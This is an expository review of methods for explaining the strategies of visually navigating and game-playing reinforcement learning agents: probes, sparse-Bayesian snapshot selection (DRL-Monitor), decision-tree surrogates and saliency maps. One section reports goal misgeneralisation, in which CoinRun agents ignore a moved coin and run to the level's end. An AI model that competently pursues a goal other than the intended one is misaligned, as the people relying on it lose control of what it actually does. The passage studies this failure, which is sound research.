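# How well snapshots of internal states explain the strategy of a visually navigating reinforcement learning agent

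## What a snapshot of a navigating agent contains and what counts as its strategy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from reward. At each time step the agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent to collect more total reward. A visually navigating agent receives images, such as camera frames or game screens, and outputs movements such as "forward" or "turn left". Its designers choose the reward and the training procedure, but they do not write the method it uses to find its way. Although they can count how often it arrives, they have to find out after training how it gets there and what it would do in a building unlike those it trained in.

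To take a snapshot, researchers stop the agent at a chosen moment and record the frame it sees, the action it is about to take, and the numbers inside its neural network. The agent's strategy is the goal, plan, or rule that produces its actions. Explaining the strategy from snapshots is difficult mainly because the strategy also has to cover moments that nobody has recorded yet.

### The agent, its values and its memory

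*Vision-based Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulhánek, Derner and colleagues, 2019) describes a fairly typical agent of this kind. A simulated robot is given a picture of the view from its target position and has to reach that position using only camera images, without a map. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the images and output grids of numbers that keep the picture's layout. A memory layer follows, and then two outputs. One is the policy, the function that gives each action a probability based on what the agent sees and remembers. The other estimates how much reward is still to come.

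Many agents instead estimate a Q-value for every available action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected total reward from taking an action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay:

Q(state, action) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

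For example, suppose an agent is in a corridor of ten squares, numbered 1 to 10 from west to east. It earns a reward of 1 for stepping onto the target on square 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From square 4 the target is six steps away, so stepping east has a Q-value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Stepping west and then turning round takes eight steps, so stepping west has a Q-value of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent that picks the action with the higher Q-value therefore steps east.

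The agent can see everything it needs in the corridor from a single frame, but a building is harder. Kulhánek and colleagues point out that when a robot faces a blank wall, many different positions yield the same or nearly the same image. Earlier designers had dealt with this by feeding the network the last four frames instead of one. Kulhánek and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. In their experiments it did better than the four frames, which were too few to capture what the agent had met while exploring. Two snapshots with identical frames can therefore come with different actions, because the agent reached the wall by different routes and its hidden state differs.

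### What to record, when, and how to read it

A frame paired with the action taken is the easiest snapshot to obtain, since it requires no access to the network. Value estimates add a ranking of the alternatives. Estimates of 0.59 and 0.48, for example, indicate a preference for the first option, while equal estimates would indicate indifference. A saliency map marks the parts of the frame to which the agent's output is most sensitive, which researchers estimate from the network's gradients or by disturbing parts of the frame. It does not show how the network represents those pixels or uses them from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, stresses this limit.

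A researcher can save the network's activations, the numbers its units output for a given input. In a convolutional layer, these form grids, called channels, that line up with the image. If the agent has memory, the researcher can also save its hidden state, which is the natural place to look for anything the agent retains about parts of the building it can no longer see.

Every method then involves two choices, and the first is which moments to keep. Saulières describes methods that summarise an agent by "critical states", which each work defines differently, and others that use Q-values to find important moments and then show what came just before and after. The selection rule affects what a viewer can learn. For example, a rule might keep the moments with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values. In the corridor that gap is 0.19 on square 9 and 0.11 on square 4, so the rule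 would keep squares near the target and leave out the agent's behaviour far from it.

The other choice is how to interpret the saved data. A person can look at the frames and guess the agent's strategy. A surrogate model, such as a small decision tree, can imitate the agent's actions or values in a form that people can follow. Activations and hidden states are hard to interpret by eye, so researchers usually use a probe.

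### Probes, and who did the work

A probe is a simple model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. The researcher runs the agent, saves its activations at many moments, labels each moment with the fact (say, whether the target is to the left or to the right), and fits the probe to these pairs. A linear probe gives each possible answer *k* a score *wₖ · g*, where *g* is the list of activations and *wₖ* is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Fitting the probe does not change the agent. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) stresses that probes only measure how separable the answers are at a given layer and do not affect the model's training.

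However, a probe may score highly because the network has worked out the fact, or because the probe has learned to work it out from the network's internal state. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how large this problem can be in a language model. It trained probes to name the part of speech of each word, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a random label, so that only memorising could help. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between real and control scores, called selectivity, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other, although their accuracy on the real task was almost the same. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, also reports that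 selectivity is mostly high for linear probes and low for non-linear ones.

This caution also applies to navigation, at least as a reason to ask for controls. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) describes probes that use the frozen visual layers of trained navigation agents to estimate where the goal image lies relative to the current view. These probes contain a network with 1,024 hidden units, close to the 1,000 that Hewitt and Liang judged to be more than their task needed.

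A more direct control for an agent that works from images is to train the same probe on the raw frame. If the probe does as well on the frame as on the activations, its success is no evidence that the network computed anything. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this control with an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Probes trained to predict the agent's future moves did far better when given the agent's memory than when given only the board. The smallest probe had just 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself.

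Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the agent uses it. Barez and colleagues note that a network can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A failed probe also does not show that useful information is missing. *LCLA* (2026) presents a navigation model that learns to imitate the internal code of a teacher with access to the true layout of the scene. Linear probes recovered the goal's position and distance almost perfectly from the teacher's code but recovered almost nothing from the learner's, with an R² (the share of variation a probe accounts for) near zero. Yet when the researchers fed both codes into the same action-producing layers, the steering directions agreed 84.3% of the time. The match was loose, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 for the two wheel commands, but it shows that the learner's code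 held something useful for steering in a form the probes did not detect.

### What counts as a strategy

An agent's policy determines what it does in every situation, but the policy is the whole network, and printing out its weights would predict every action without explaining any. A strategy is a description short enough to state that still predicts what the agent will do in situations not yet recorded. "It turned left at the junction and then went straight" is not a strategy, because it only describes one run. "It follows the left-hand wall" is one, because it also predicts what the agent will do on other runs, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong.

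In the corridor example, suppose the target stayed on square 10 throughout training. A researcher starts the agent from various squares and keeps twenty snapshots, and the agent steps east in all of them. "Walk to the target" and "walk east" both fit, because they assign the same action to each of the nine squares where the agent can be. The snapshots are therefore equally probable under either rule, and collecting two thousand would not change that. Recording more at each moment may not distinguish the rules either. Q-values that rise towards square 10 fit closeness to the target and closeness to the end of the corridor equally well, and a bright patch at the east end of a saliency map could belong to the target or to the wall behind it.

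Now the researcher moves the target to square 2 and starts the agent on square 6. One rule predicts a step west and the other a step east, so a single snapshot distinguishes them. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to the scene or to the agent's activations that tests whether behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. An intervention distinguishes only between rules that predict different outcomes. If the agent still goes east, it may be following a direction or heading for a mark on the east wall, and the researcher would have to move the mark to find out which.

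The same thing has happened with real agents. CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. It can be partial, as in one maze-solving network that heads for the cheese in some mazes and for a corner in others.

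An agent's score may not reveal its strategy. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The write-up suggests that its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) corrected the agent's behavior by varying the training levels. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere. The ambiguity in a snapshot therefore began in the training data, where the reward did not distinguish seeking the coin from moving right.

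### Five checks on an inferred strategy

The weakest check is whether the proposed strategy fits the run it came from. A standard measure for surrogate models is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the share of recorded states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. A low score is enough to reject an explanation, but a high score proves little, since both rules score 100% in the corridor. A trivial rule can also score high. If an agent moves forward nine times out of ten, the rule "always move forward" has a fidelity of 90% even though it misses every turn.

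Predicting actions in new states is a harder test, provided the researcher commits to the prediction before running the agent. It catches explanations tailored to the recorded run. How much more it shows depends on how new the states are. In a corridor of twelve squares with the target still at the east end, both rules pass again. Testing in new states of a familiar kind can show that an explanation is reliable under familiar conditions, which is enough for some purposes, but it cannot reveal a shortcut that works throughout those conditions.

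Changing the scene, the check that decided the corridor case, can establish which features of the surroundings the agent's behaviour depends on. However, an agent may fail in an altered scene because it can't cope with the change, and this has to be distinguished from pursuing a different goal. The 2021 CoinRun study counts agents that die or get stuck as failures of capability, and limits goal misgeneralisation to agents that miss the coin but still run competently to the end. Researchers can test only a finite set of altered scenes, so some remain untried. The method also doesn't examine the inside of the network, so it cannot confirm that the activations in a snapshot had any part in the behaviour.

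To test whether the agent uses information in its internal state, the researcher has to edit that state. Suppose a probe decodes the target's position from the corridor agent's activations. If the target never moved while the probe was being trained, the probe can output "square 10" every time and be right, so the researcher must first vary the target's position. Even if the probe still decodes the position correctly, the agent may walk east wherever the target is, without using that information. The researcher can check this by leaving the scene unchanged and overwriting those activations with the ones that occur when the target is in the west. If the agent turns around, the activations the probe decoded were driving its movement.

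Barez and colleagues propose several measures for such edits, including necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the researcher overwrites a component with neutral values. If an agent reached its target in 80% of runs before the edit and 20% after, its necessity score would be 0.75. Sufficiency is the share of performance that survives when the researcher overwrites everything else. They advise comparing both scores with the effect of editing random components of the same size, because damage to a network tends to lower performance whatever the damaged part does. They also warn that an edit can identify one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Edits work best combined with changes of scene, since an agent may rely on something different outside the familiar scenes where an edit succeeded. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation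 Models Rely on* (2026) studies robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "go past the sofa". It combines changes to the input with edits to hidden activations, because a good success rate does not prove that the parts of the system work as intended.

Whether an explanation is true is separate from whether people who see it can answer questions about the agent correctly. A correct account of a network's activations may be unreadable, and a decision tree may be easy to follow but wrong. In the SILVER study, 30 people looked at a decision tree and inferred which action it would choose. The researchers marked the answers against the tree's output, so the result shows that people could read the tree. Only the fidelity score shows how closely the tree matches the agent. Barez and colleagues propose a fairer measure, which is how much more often people predict the model's behaviour correctly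 with the explanation than without it.

Such tests are uncommon. Saulières counted 55 user studies among 238 works on explaining reinforcement learning agents. The tasks given to participants also vary. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), thirteen graduate students looked for the event that switched a driving agent from one behaviour to another, then used the explanation system to test their own hypotheses. According to *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), most earlier work had asked people to predict the agent's next action. In the corridor, they would answer "east" whichever rule they believed the agent followed. In that study, 100 participants had to identify the agent's goal instead. They also rated how easy they found the task, and their ratings did not correlate with their accuracy.

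## Recorded moments from an agent learning a small visual maze

An agent in training passes through too many moments for a researcher to examine them all, so someone has to choose which frames to keep. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Monitor for Snapshot Recording* (2018), Dao, Mishra and Lee described DRL-Monitor, a program that makes this choice automatically. It runs while the agent learns and stores a small set of "snapshot images", each with the action taken and a weight. Most earlier work on visualising networks had examined them only after training, and Dao and colleagues also wanted to see how the agent's behaviour developed. They tried the program on a small maze and two Atari games.

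DRL-Monitor fits a surrogate model to the agent's Q-values and keeps the moments needed for a good fit. What the stored images can explain therefore depends on how the surrogate works.

### How the program compares two moments

The agent in all three experiments is a Double DQN, a network that takes an image and outputs one Q-value for each action. It learns from a replay buffer, a store of up to 50,000 past steps, each containing a frame, an action, a reward and the next frame. Training repeatedly draws 64 of these steps at random and moves the Q-value of the action taken towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A Double DQN picks that next action with the current network and estimates its value with a copy whose weights change more slowly.

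DRL-Monitor takes the activations of the layer just before the Q-values, which Dao and colleagues call the agent's "perception" of the frame. It also turns each action into a pair of numbers: left is (−1, 0), right is (1, 0), up is (0, 1) and down is (0, −1). It then scores how alike two moments are by multiplying a state kernel by an action kernel. A kernel is a function that measures similarity, here from 1 for identical inputs down towards 0 for very different ones:

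k(x, x′) = k_state(p, p′) × k_action(a, a′)

Here *p* and *p′* are the two perceptions, and *a* and *a′* are the two actions. Both kernels have the form exp(−c·d²), where *d* is the distance between the inputs and *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer*, a 2019 follow-up by Dao and Lee, sets *c* to 1 for actions. Two copies of the same frame then score 1 if the agent moved left both times, 0.14 if it moved left once and up once, and 0.02 if it moved left once and right once. Two moments therefore count as alike only if both their frames and their actions are alike.

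### Which moments it keeps

The surrogate estimates the Q-value of a moment *x* as a weighted sum of its similarities to the moments already kept:

Q̂(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + w₂k(x, x₂) + …

A moment with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the sum. The program uses sparse Bayesian learning to get a good fit with as few non-zero weights as possible. Tipping (2001) introduced this general method for regression and classification in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*.

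The method starts by assuming that each weight is probably close to 0. It expresses this as a normal distribution centred on 0, with a separate number α for each moment that sets how narrow the distribution is. The larger α is, the closer the weight stays to 0, and an infinite α fixes the weight at 0, which removes the moment from the model. The program searches for the values of α that make the agent's Q-values most probable under the model.

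Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, showed that the best α for one moment has an exact formula if the others stay fixed. It depends on two numbers. The quality factor *q* measures how well the moment's pattern of similarities lines up with the part of the Q-values that the other kept moments leave unexplained. The sparsity factor *s* depends on how far that pattern overlaps with theirs. Including the moment changes the log-probability of the Q-values by

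½ [ln α − ln(α + s) + q²/(α + s)]

If q² is greater than *s*, this expression has its maximum at α = s²/(q² − s), and the program keeps the moment. Otherwise the expression is negative for every finite α, so leaving the moment out is always better.

Suppose a moment has q² = 9 and s = 4. The program keeps it with α = 16/(9 − 4) = 3.2, which raises the log-probability by about 0.22. Its expected weight, q/(α + s), is about 0.42 if *q* is 3 and −0.42 if *q* is −3. A second moment has q² = 3 and s = 4, so the program deletes it. Keeping it with α = 3.2 would have lowered the log-probability by about 0.20.

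Adding or deleting a moment changes *q* and *s* for the others, so the program has to go through them repeatedly until the set stops changing. DRL-Monitor does this with the fast procedure that Tipping and Faul developed in *Fast Marginal Likelihood Maximisation for Sparse Bayesian Models* (2003).

The program then checks the surrogate's fit. It discards the candidates unless the surrogate's error is less than τ times the error from always guessing the average Q-value. Dao and colleagues set τ to 0.5 for the maze and 0.1 for the Atari games, so the surrogate had to account for more than 75% of the variation in Q-values in the maze and more than 99% in the games.

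Candidates that pass this filter go into permanent storage. If a candidate has a similarity above 0.99 to a stored image, the program keeps the stored image and updates only its weight. In these experiments, the new weight completely replaced the old one. The images therefore accumulate throughout training, while the weights reflect recent fits. A snapshot is "active" if its weight is not close to 0.

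### The maze and what the snapshots showed

The maze is an 8 × 8 grid of blocks, which the agent receives as an 80 × 80 pixel colour picture. The agent starts on a pink block and has to reach a green one, with black blocks as obstacles. Each move earns a reward of −1. If the agent runs into an obstacle or the outer edge, it stays where it is and earns −5. Reaching the goal earns +30 and ends the game. Because the picture shows the whole maze, the agent doesn't need the memory that a robot facing a blank wall needs.

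Dao and colleagues drew the active snapshots at three stages of training, using green arrows for actions with positive weights and red arrows for those with negative weights. Some snapshots had negative weights early and midway through training, but only those with positive weights remained once training had converged. Snapshots had high weights along the route to the goal and low weights on the right-hand side of the maze.

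Dao and colleagues then ran the trained agent from two starting points. From the start used in training, it took the best path, and the snapshots most similar to each junction showed the correct turns. From a new start, it took a poorer path. They interpreted the most similar snapshots there as showing when the agent went wrong and which decisions were wrong. More generally, they concluded that the snapshots explain the rule the agent uses to choose actions.

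### What a weight measures

Dao and colleagues give two reasons for these patterns that have little to do with such a rule. They say negative snapshots disappear because the replay buffer fills with successful steps once the agent mostly repeats what it has learned. They attribute the low weights on the right to exploration, since every training run began at the top left and the agent seldom practised from the other side. To that extent, the weights reflect the agent's recent experience.

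The rewards are another reason to expect positive weights. Suppose the final move earns 30 without the usual penalty of 1. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the Q-value of the best move is then 30 next to the goal, about 18.8 ten moves away, and still positive up to 27 moves away. When nearly all Q-values are positive, a surrogate that computes a weighted sum of positive similarities needs mainly positive weights.

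A high Q-value does not mean that a decision is good either. An agent next to the goal that runs into a wall loses 5 but can still collect the 30 on its next move, so the mistake has a Q-value of −5 + 0.99 × 30, or 24.7. A perfect move ten steps from the goal has a Q-value of only 18.8. The agent's choice depends on how the actions rank on its current square, and a snapshot's weight does not give that ranking. Other methods select moments by the spread of Q-values across the available actions, which is more directly related to the agent's choice.

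Negative weights can be equally misleading. Suppose two moments have a similarity of 0.8 and Q-values of 10 and 5. An exact fit gives the first a weight of about 16.7 and the second about −8.3. The second moment has a positive Q-value, but its weight is negative to offset the first moment's large contribution to the surrogate's estimate there. In the maze drawings it would be a red arrow, and a viewer could easily take it for a move the agent had learned to avoid.

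The filter is also loose compared with the differences in Q-value that decide a move. On a route of fourteen moves, the Q-values of the correct moves run from about 14.1 to 30, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. With τ at 0.5, the surrogate can have a typical error of almost 2.5 and still pass. The difference between stepping towards the goal and stepping back is also about 2.5, so a surrogate could pass the filter and still rank those two moves wrongly on some squares.

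### Whether the surrogate shares the network's reasons

Even a surrogate with accurate Q-values would calculate them differently from the network. The surrogate compares the current moment with stored moments, while the trained network passes the perception through its final layer without using any stored frames. The "most relevant" snapshots at a junction are therefore the ones most relevant to the surrogate's estimate. To find out whether a recorded moment had shaped the agent's policy, a researcher would have to train another agent without that moment, or without similar moments, and compare the two agents.

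The surrogate uses the network's own visual processing, so it is tied more closely to the agent than a model fitted to raw frames would be. However, agreement on recorded moments doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. As a frame becomes less like any of the stored ones, its similarities all fall towards 0, and so do the surrogate's Q-values for every action, even though the network may still give one action a much higher Q-value than the others. The surrogate is therefore least useful in unfamiliar situations, which are where a description of the agent's strategy has to make predictions.

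Starting the agent from the new point is the only behavioural check in the maze, and Dao and colleagues did not score it. They describe the path as suboptimal and display the nearest snapshots beside it, but they did not use the snapshots to predict the path. They could have made a prediction, because low weights on the right-hand side suggest that the agent would do worse from there. The maze has at most 64 squares, so they could have started the agent from every free one, measured how much longer its path was than the shortest possible path, and compared the difference with the nearby weights.

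The maze is also small enough to describe the policy completely. A researcher can place the agent on each free square and draw an arrow for the action with the highest Q-value, which takes fewer than 64 arrows. Dao and colleagues could have used these arrows as an exact answer to score the surrogate against. But even the full set would leave the agent's goal uncertain, because the green block stayed in one place, like the target in the corridor.

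### From a maze to Pong and Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari games, a complete set of arrows is impossible, so selecting moments becomes more useful, but the selection was still large. In Pong, where the agent moves a bar up and down to return a ball, DRL-Monitor had stored 764 snapshots by the end of training, of which 221 were active. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it, it had stored 993 snapshots, of which 236 were active.

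Dao and colleagues therefore looked at the three snapshots with the largest weights, positive or negative, at several stages of training. In Pong, the early snapshots showed moments that led directly to losing a point. Later ones showed the agent returning the ball when it was close, and the last ones also included moves made while the ball was far away. This is a plausible order for learning the game, but one might also expect the Q-values to become accurate in this order, since reward reaches the moments just before a point first and earlier moments only after more training.

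In Ms. Pac-Man, the top snapshots after 300,000 steps concerned standing still, which Dao and colleagues took to mean that the agent had learned to keep moving. After 1.2 million steps, they showed moves towards food. After 2.4 million, one had a negative weight and seemed to show the agent avoiding a ghost, but the other two had positive weights for moves towards food with a ghost nearby. Dao and colleagues concluded that the agent valued food too much and staying alive too little, and they call this the key reason a Double DQN falls short of human scores in the game. They suggest that the replay buffer may have held too few negative rewards compared with positive ones.

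*Evidence-based Debugging with DRL-Monitor* (Dao and Lee, 2019) presented the same behaviour as a bug that the program had caught. It proposed training an agent on the evidence in such cases, but reported no repaired Ms. Pac-Man agent. Two of the 236 active images suggest this explanation, but they can't establish how often the agent takes such risks or whether the risks lose it points. Moving towards food near a ghost can be the right choice if the agent has time to get away.

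The scoring is another possible explanation. Dao and colleagues describe a game in which a dot earns 10 points, while a ghost costs the agent a life but no points. Danger then affects the Q-values only through the dots the agent will no longer be able to eat. Researchers could test the two explanations separately by rebalancing the replay buffer in one experiment and adding a penalty for each lost life in another. In both, they would need to record the agent's score and how often ghosts catch it.

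### Later uses of the snapshots

The doctoral dissertation *Snapshot-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dao, 2022) reprinted the 2018 work and extended it in three directions, one of which was to use the snapshots in training. Dao and Lee had already used sparse Bayesian learning to select steps in the replay buffer, and had drawn half of every training batch from those steps. They compared this with ordinary replay and with prioritised replay, which favours steps whose outcomes the network predicted badly. Across 11 Atari games, they reported an average improvement of 47% over ordinary replay, after adjusting the scores for human performance.

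Most of these games had only one training run. Dao and Lee ran Boxing and Enduro five times each and found significant differences between the methods in both. The 47% is also hard to interpret because the adjustment divides by the gap between the ordinary agent's score and a human's, which can produce a very large ratio when the scores are close. Dao and Lee did not test an agent that replayed an equal number of randomly tagged steps, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the choice of moments.

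Ms. Pac-Man was among the games where scores improved, which is consistent with the idea that its replay buffer had been unbalanced. But Dao and Lee reported only the scores, so it is unclear whether the new agent was more careful around ghosts. In any case, a moment can be useful for training even if it doesn't help explain the strategy the agent learns.

Dao also extended the method to reduce the number of snapshots. The number was high partly because the action kernel treats two nearly identical frames as different moments if the agent took different actions. Dao therefore fitted the surrogate to the state value, a single estimate of how much reward will follow from a frame. A mask also removed the parts of each frame that had little effect on the chosen action, so that frames with the same important parts could count as alike. In Pong, the number of snapshots fell from 764 to 357 without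 the mask and to 78 with the strictest mask. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks worth one point each, the strictest mask reduced the number from 414 to 124, but the surrogate's typical error rose from 0 to 1.82.

The comparison with the original 764 is rough, since Dao also changed the agent's learning algorithm and the form of the kernel. A more serious problem is that a state value doesn't distinguish between actions. With a surrogate fitted to Q-values, a researcher can at least compare the action it ranks highest with the agent's choice. State values alone don't allow this, so although the smaller set is easier to look through, the model behind it can no longer predict what the agent will do.

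The remaining extension used snapshots to keep an agent from forgetting old tasks while it learned new ones. Dao trained agents on five successive versions of two simple games, Catcher and Flappy Bird, for 25,000 steps per version. The program stored between 755 and 1,665 snapshots per version, and additional training terms kept the network's encodings and Q-values for these snapshots stable. The agents retained their earlier skills and scored higher than agents trained with Meta-Experience Replay, an established method.

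These results are evidence that the selected moments contain useful information about a task, but we can infer little from them about whether a person can learn the agent's strategy by studying those moments. More than a thousand images is too many to study for a game as simple as Flappy Bird. Dao acknowledges that the number is still a problem after masking and suggests grouping similar snapshots. The dissertation's experiments measure scores, numbers of snapshots and errors of fit, but they don't test whether people can predict what an agent will do.

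### Readable policies that can play the game

A surrogate that can choose actions can be put to a more demanding test by letting it play in the agent's place. DRL-Monitor's original surrogate could have done this in the maze by taking the action with the highest estimated Q-value at each step, but Dao and colleagues reported no such run. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) scored their surrogates' play in three games. Besides Ms. Pac-Man, these were RoadRunner, in which a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it, and LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft.

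Qian and colleagues ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes and recorded every state it visited and the action it took there. For the Atari games, a convolutional network reduced the images to 16 numbers, or features. They then fitted three kinds of readable policy to the recorded pairs: a decision tree, a logistic regression that gives each action a probability, and a linear regression that outputs one number and rounds it to the nearest action number. They also calculated Shapley values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an action by averaging its effect over all combinations of the other features. The Shapley values help describe the policies but are not used to fit them.

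Qian and colleagues fitted ReShap's surrogate to all the visited states so that the surrogate would reflect what the agent actually does. SILVER, the earlier method that ReShap extends, used a small set of states chosen with the help of Shapley values. The two methods performed about equally well in CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, so selecting states seems not to have hurt SILVER's performance much there.

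The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's. Return is the total reward an agent earns when it plays. DQN, PPO and A2C are the algorithms that trained the agents.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
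| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

Linear regression does badly because it treats action numbers as quantities. When actions 2 and 8 are both plausible, it may output 5, which can be an unrelated movement. The trees do well in both Atari games. The table leaves out the A2C agents for these games because each took the same action in every recorded state. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 states, so the tree consists of one instruction and matches the agent perfectly.

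The LunarLander results for the DQN agent show why fidelity needs a second measure. The tree had a fidelity of 78.0% but earned less than half the agent's return, while logistic regression had a fidelity of 73.0% and earned almost twice the agent's return. One reason is that mistakes accumulate once the surrogate is in control. If disagreements occurred at random, a surrogate with a fidelity of 78% would match the agent for ten steps in a row only about 8% of the time. After a mismatch, the surrogate may reach states the agent never visited, where it has no examples to imitate. Some mistakes also matter more than others, since one wrong engine burst near the ground can lower the return more than many in the air.

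Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants a readable replacement for the agent, but it is less suitable for explaining the agent. A surrogate that gets twice the agent's return is evidently behaving differently, so its rules can't fully account for the agent's strategy. An explanation should reproduce the agent's failures as well as its successes, and a fairer test would compare where the surrogate and the agent go and how their episodes end.

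Qian and colleagues computed these scores on the full trees but cut the printed versions to three levels to keep them legible. The scores therefore don't measure how well the printed trees predict the agent.

Even the short trees are hard to interpret in the Atari games. For one state in Ms. Pac-Man, the tree for the PPO agent predicts action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. This prediction is correct for 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that follow the same path. But nobody has established what the three features represent, so we can't tell from the rule whether the agent is heading for food or escaping from a ghost. In LunarLander the features are physical quantities, so a similar path can be read as "if the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a small threshold, fire the main engine." For an agent that navigates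 by sight, someone has to identify such quantities before a tree can express its strategy.

Qian and colleagues also gave the Ms. Pac-Man tree to 50 people and asked them to work out which action it would output in four states. As in the SILVER user study, the correct answer was the tree's action, so the task tested whether people could follow the tree. The published questions list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree's first step compares feature 13 with a threshold of 0.81, so a participant with only the listed values could not have completed it.

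## Saliency maps of game-playing agents, tested by changing the game or the network

The decision trees that imitate Ms. Pac-Man agents depend on numbered features that nobody has identified. A saliency map avoids this problem by marking parts of the frame, where a viewer can recognise a ghost or a ball. Saulières counts 32 works that make such maps for reinforcement learning agents, and most of the experiments use Atari games. But a map shows only places in the frame, so a viewer has to guess what the agent does with the things there, and for several years few researchers checked their guesses.

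### Blurring the frame one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made maps for agents that play six Atari games. Each agent's network has a memory and two outputs, a policy and an estimate of future reward. To find out how much a patch of the frame matters, they blurred it and ran the network again. Blurring makes the position of a ball uncertain without adding the new edges that a grey square would introduce. The altered frame is

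I × (1 − M) + A × M

where *I* is the original frame, *A* is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and *M* is a mask that is strongest at the centre of the patch and fades out around it. Only the current frame changes, and the earlier ones stay as they were. The saliency of the patch for the policy is

S = ½ [(u₁ − u₁′)² + (u₂ − u₂′)² + …]

Here *u* is the network's raw scores for the actions, before it converts them into probabilities, and *u′* is the scores after blurring. For the reward estimate *V*, the saliency is ½(V − V′)².

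Suppose an agent gives "up", "down" and "stay" scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. With the ball blurred, the scores become 1.2, 1.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, so the saliency is ½(0.64 + 0.16), or 0.40. If the reward estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the saliency for that output is 0.08. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 frame. They then enlarged the grid of results and laid it over the game screen.

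Squaring the score changes removes their sign, so you can't tell from the 0.40 that blurring the ball switched the agent's preference from up to down. The formula also counts changes that make no difference to the agent's choice. If blurring another patch lowered all three scores by 1, the action probabilities would stay the same, but the patch would have a saliency of 1.5, almost four times that of the ball.

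### Counting only effects on the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, tried to solve this with SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It works with Q-values and first converts them into shares that add up to 1, with the share of each action proportional to exp(Q). It then removes or blurs something and measures two effects. Δp is the drop in the share of the action the agent chose. *K* equals 1/(1 + D), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and here it measures how much the shares among the other actions have shifted. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two:

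S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is low if either number is low. Suppose an agent moves left because its Q-values are 2 for left, 1 for right and 1 for staying put. The table shows three objects a researcher might remove from the frame.

| Object removed | New Q-values (left, right, stay) | Δp | K | SARFA saliency |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| C | 2, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

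Removing A makes every action worse by the same amount, so A doesn't affect the choice and SARFA gives it no saliency. An earlier method, which measured saliency as the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, would have given A a saliency of 1. B matters specifically for moving left. C matters because removing it makes moving right more attractive. Puri and colleagues want such objects to have low saliency, but in this example *K* reduces C's saliency only from 0.50 to 0.46. With just two alternatives of equal value, *K* cannot fall below 0.59, so SARFA probably filters out such objects better in chess, where there are usually many alternative moves, than in a simple video game.

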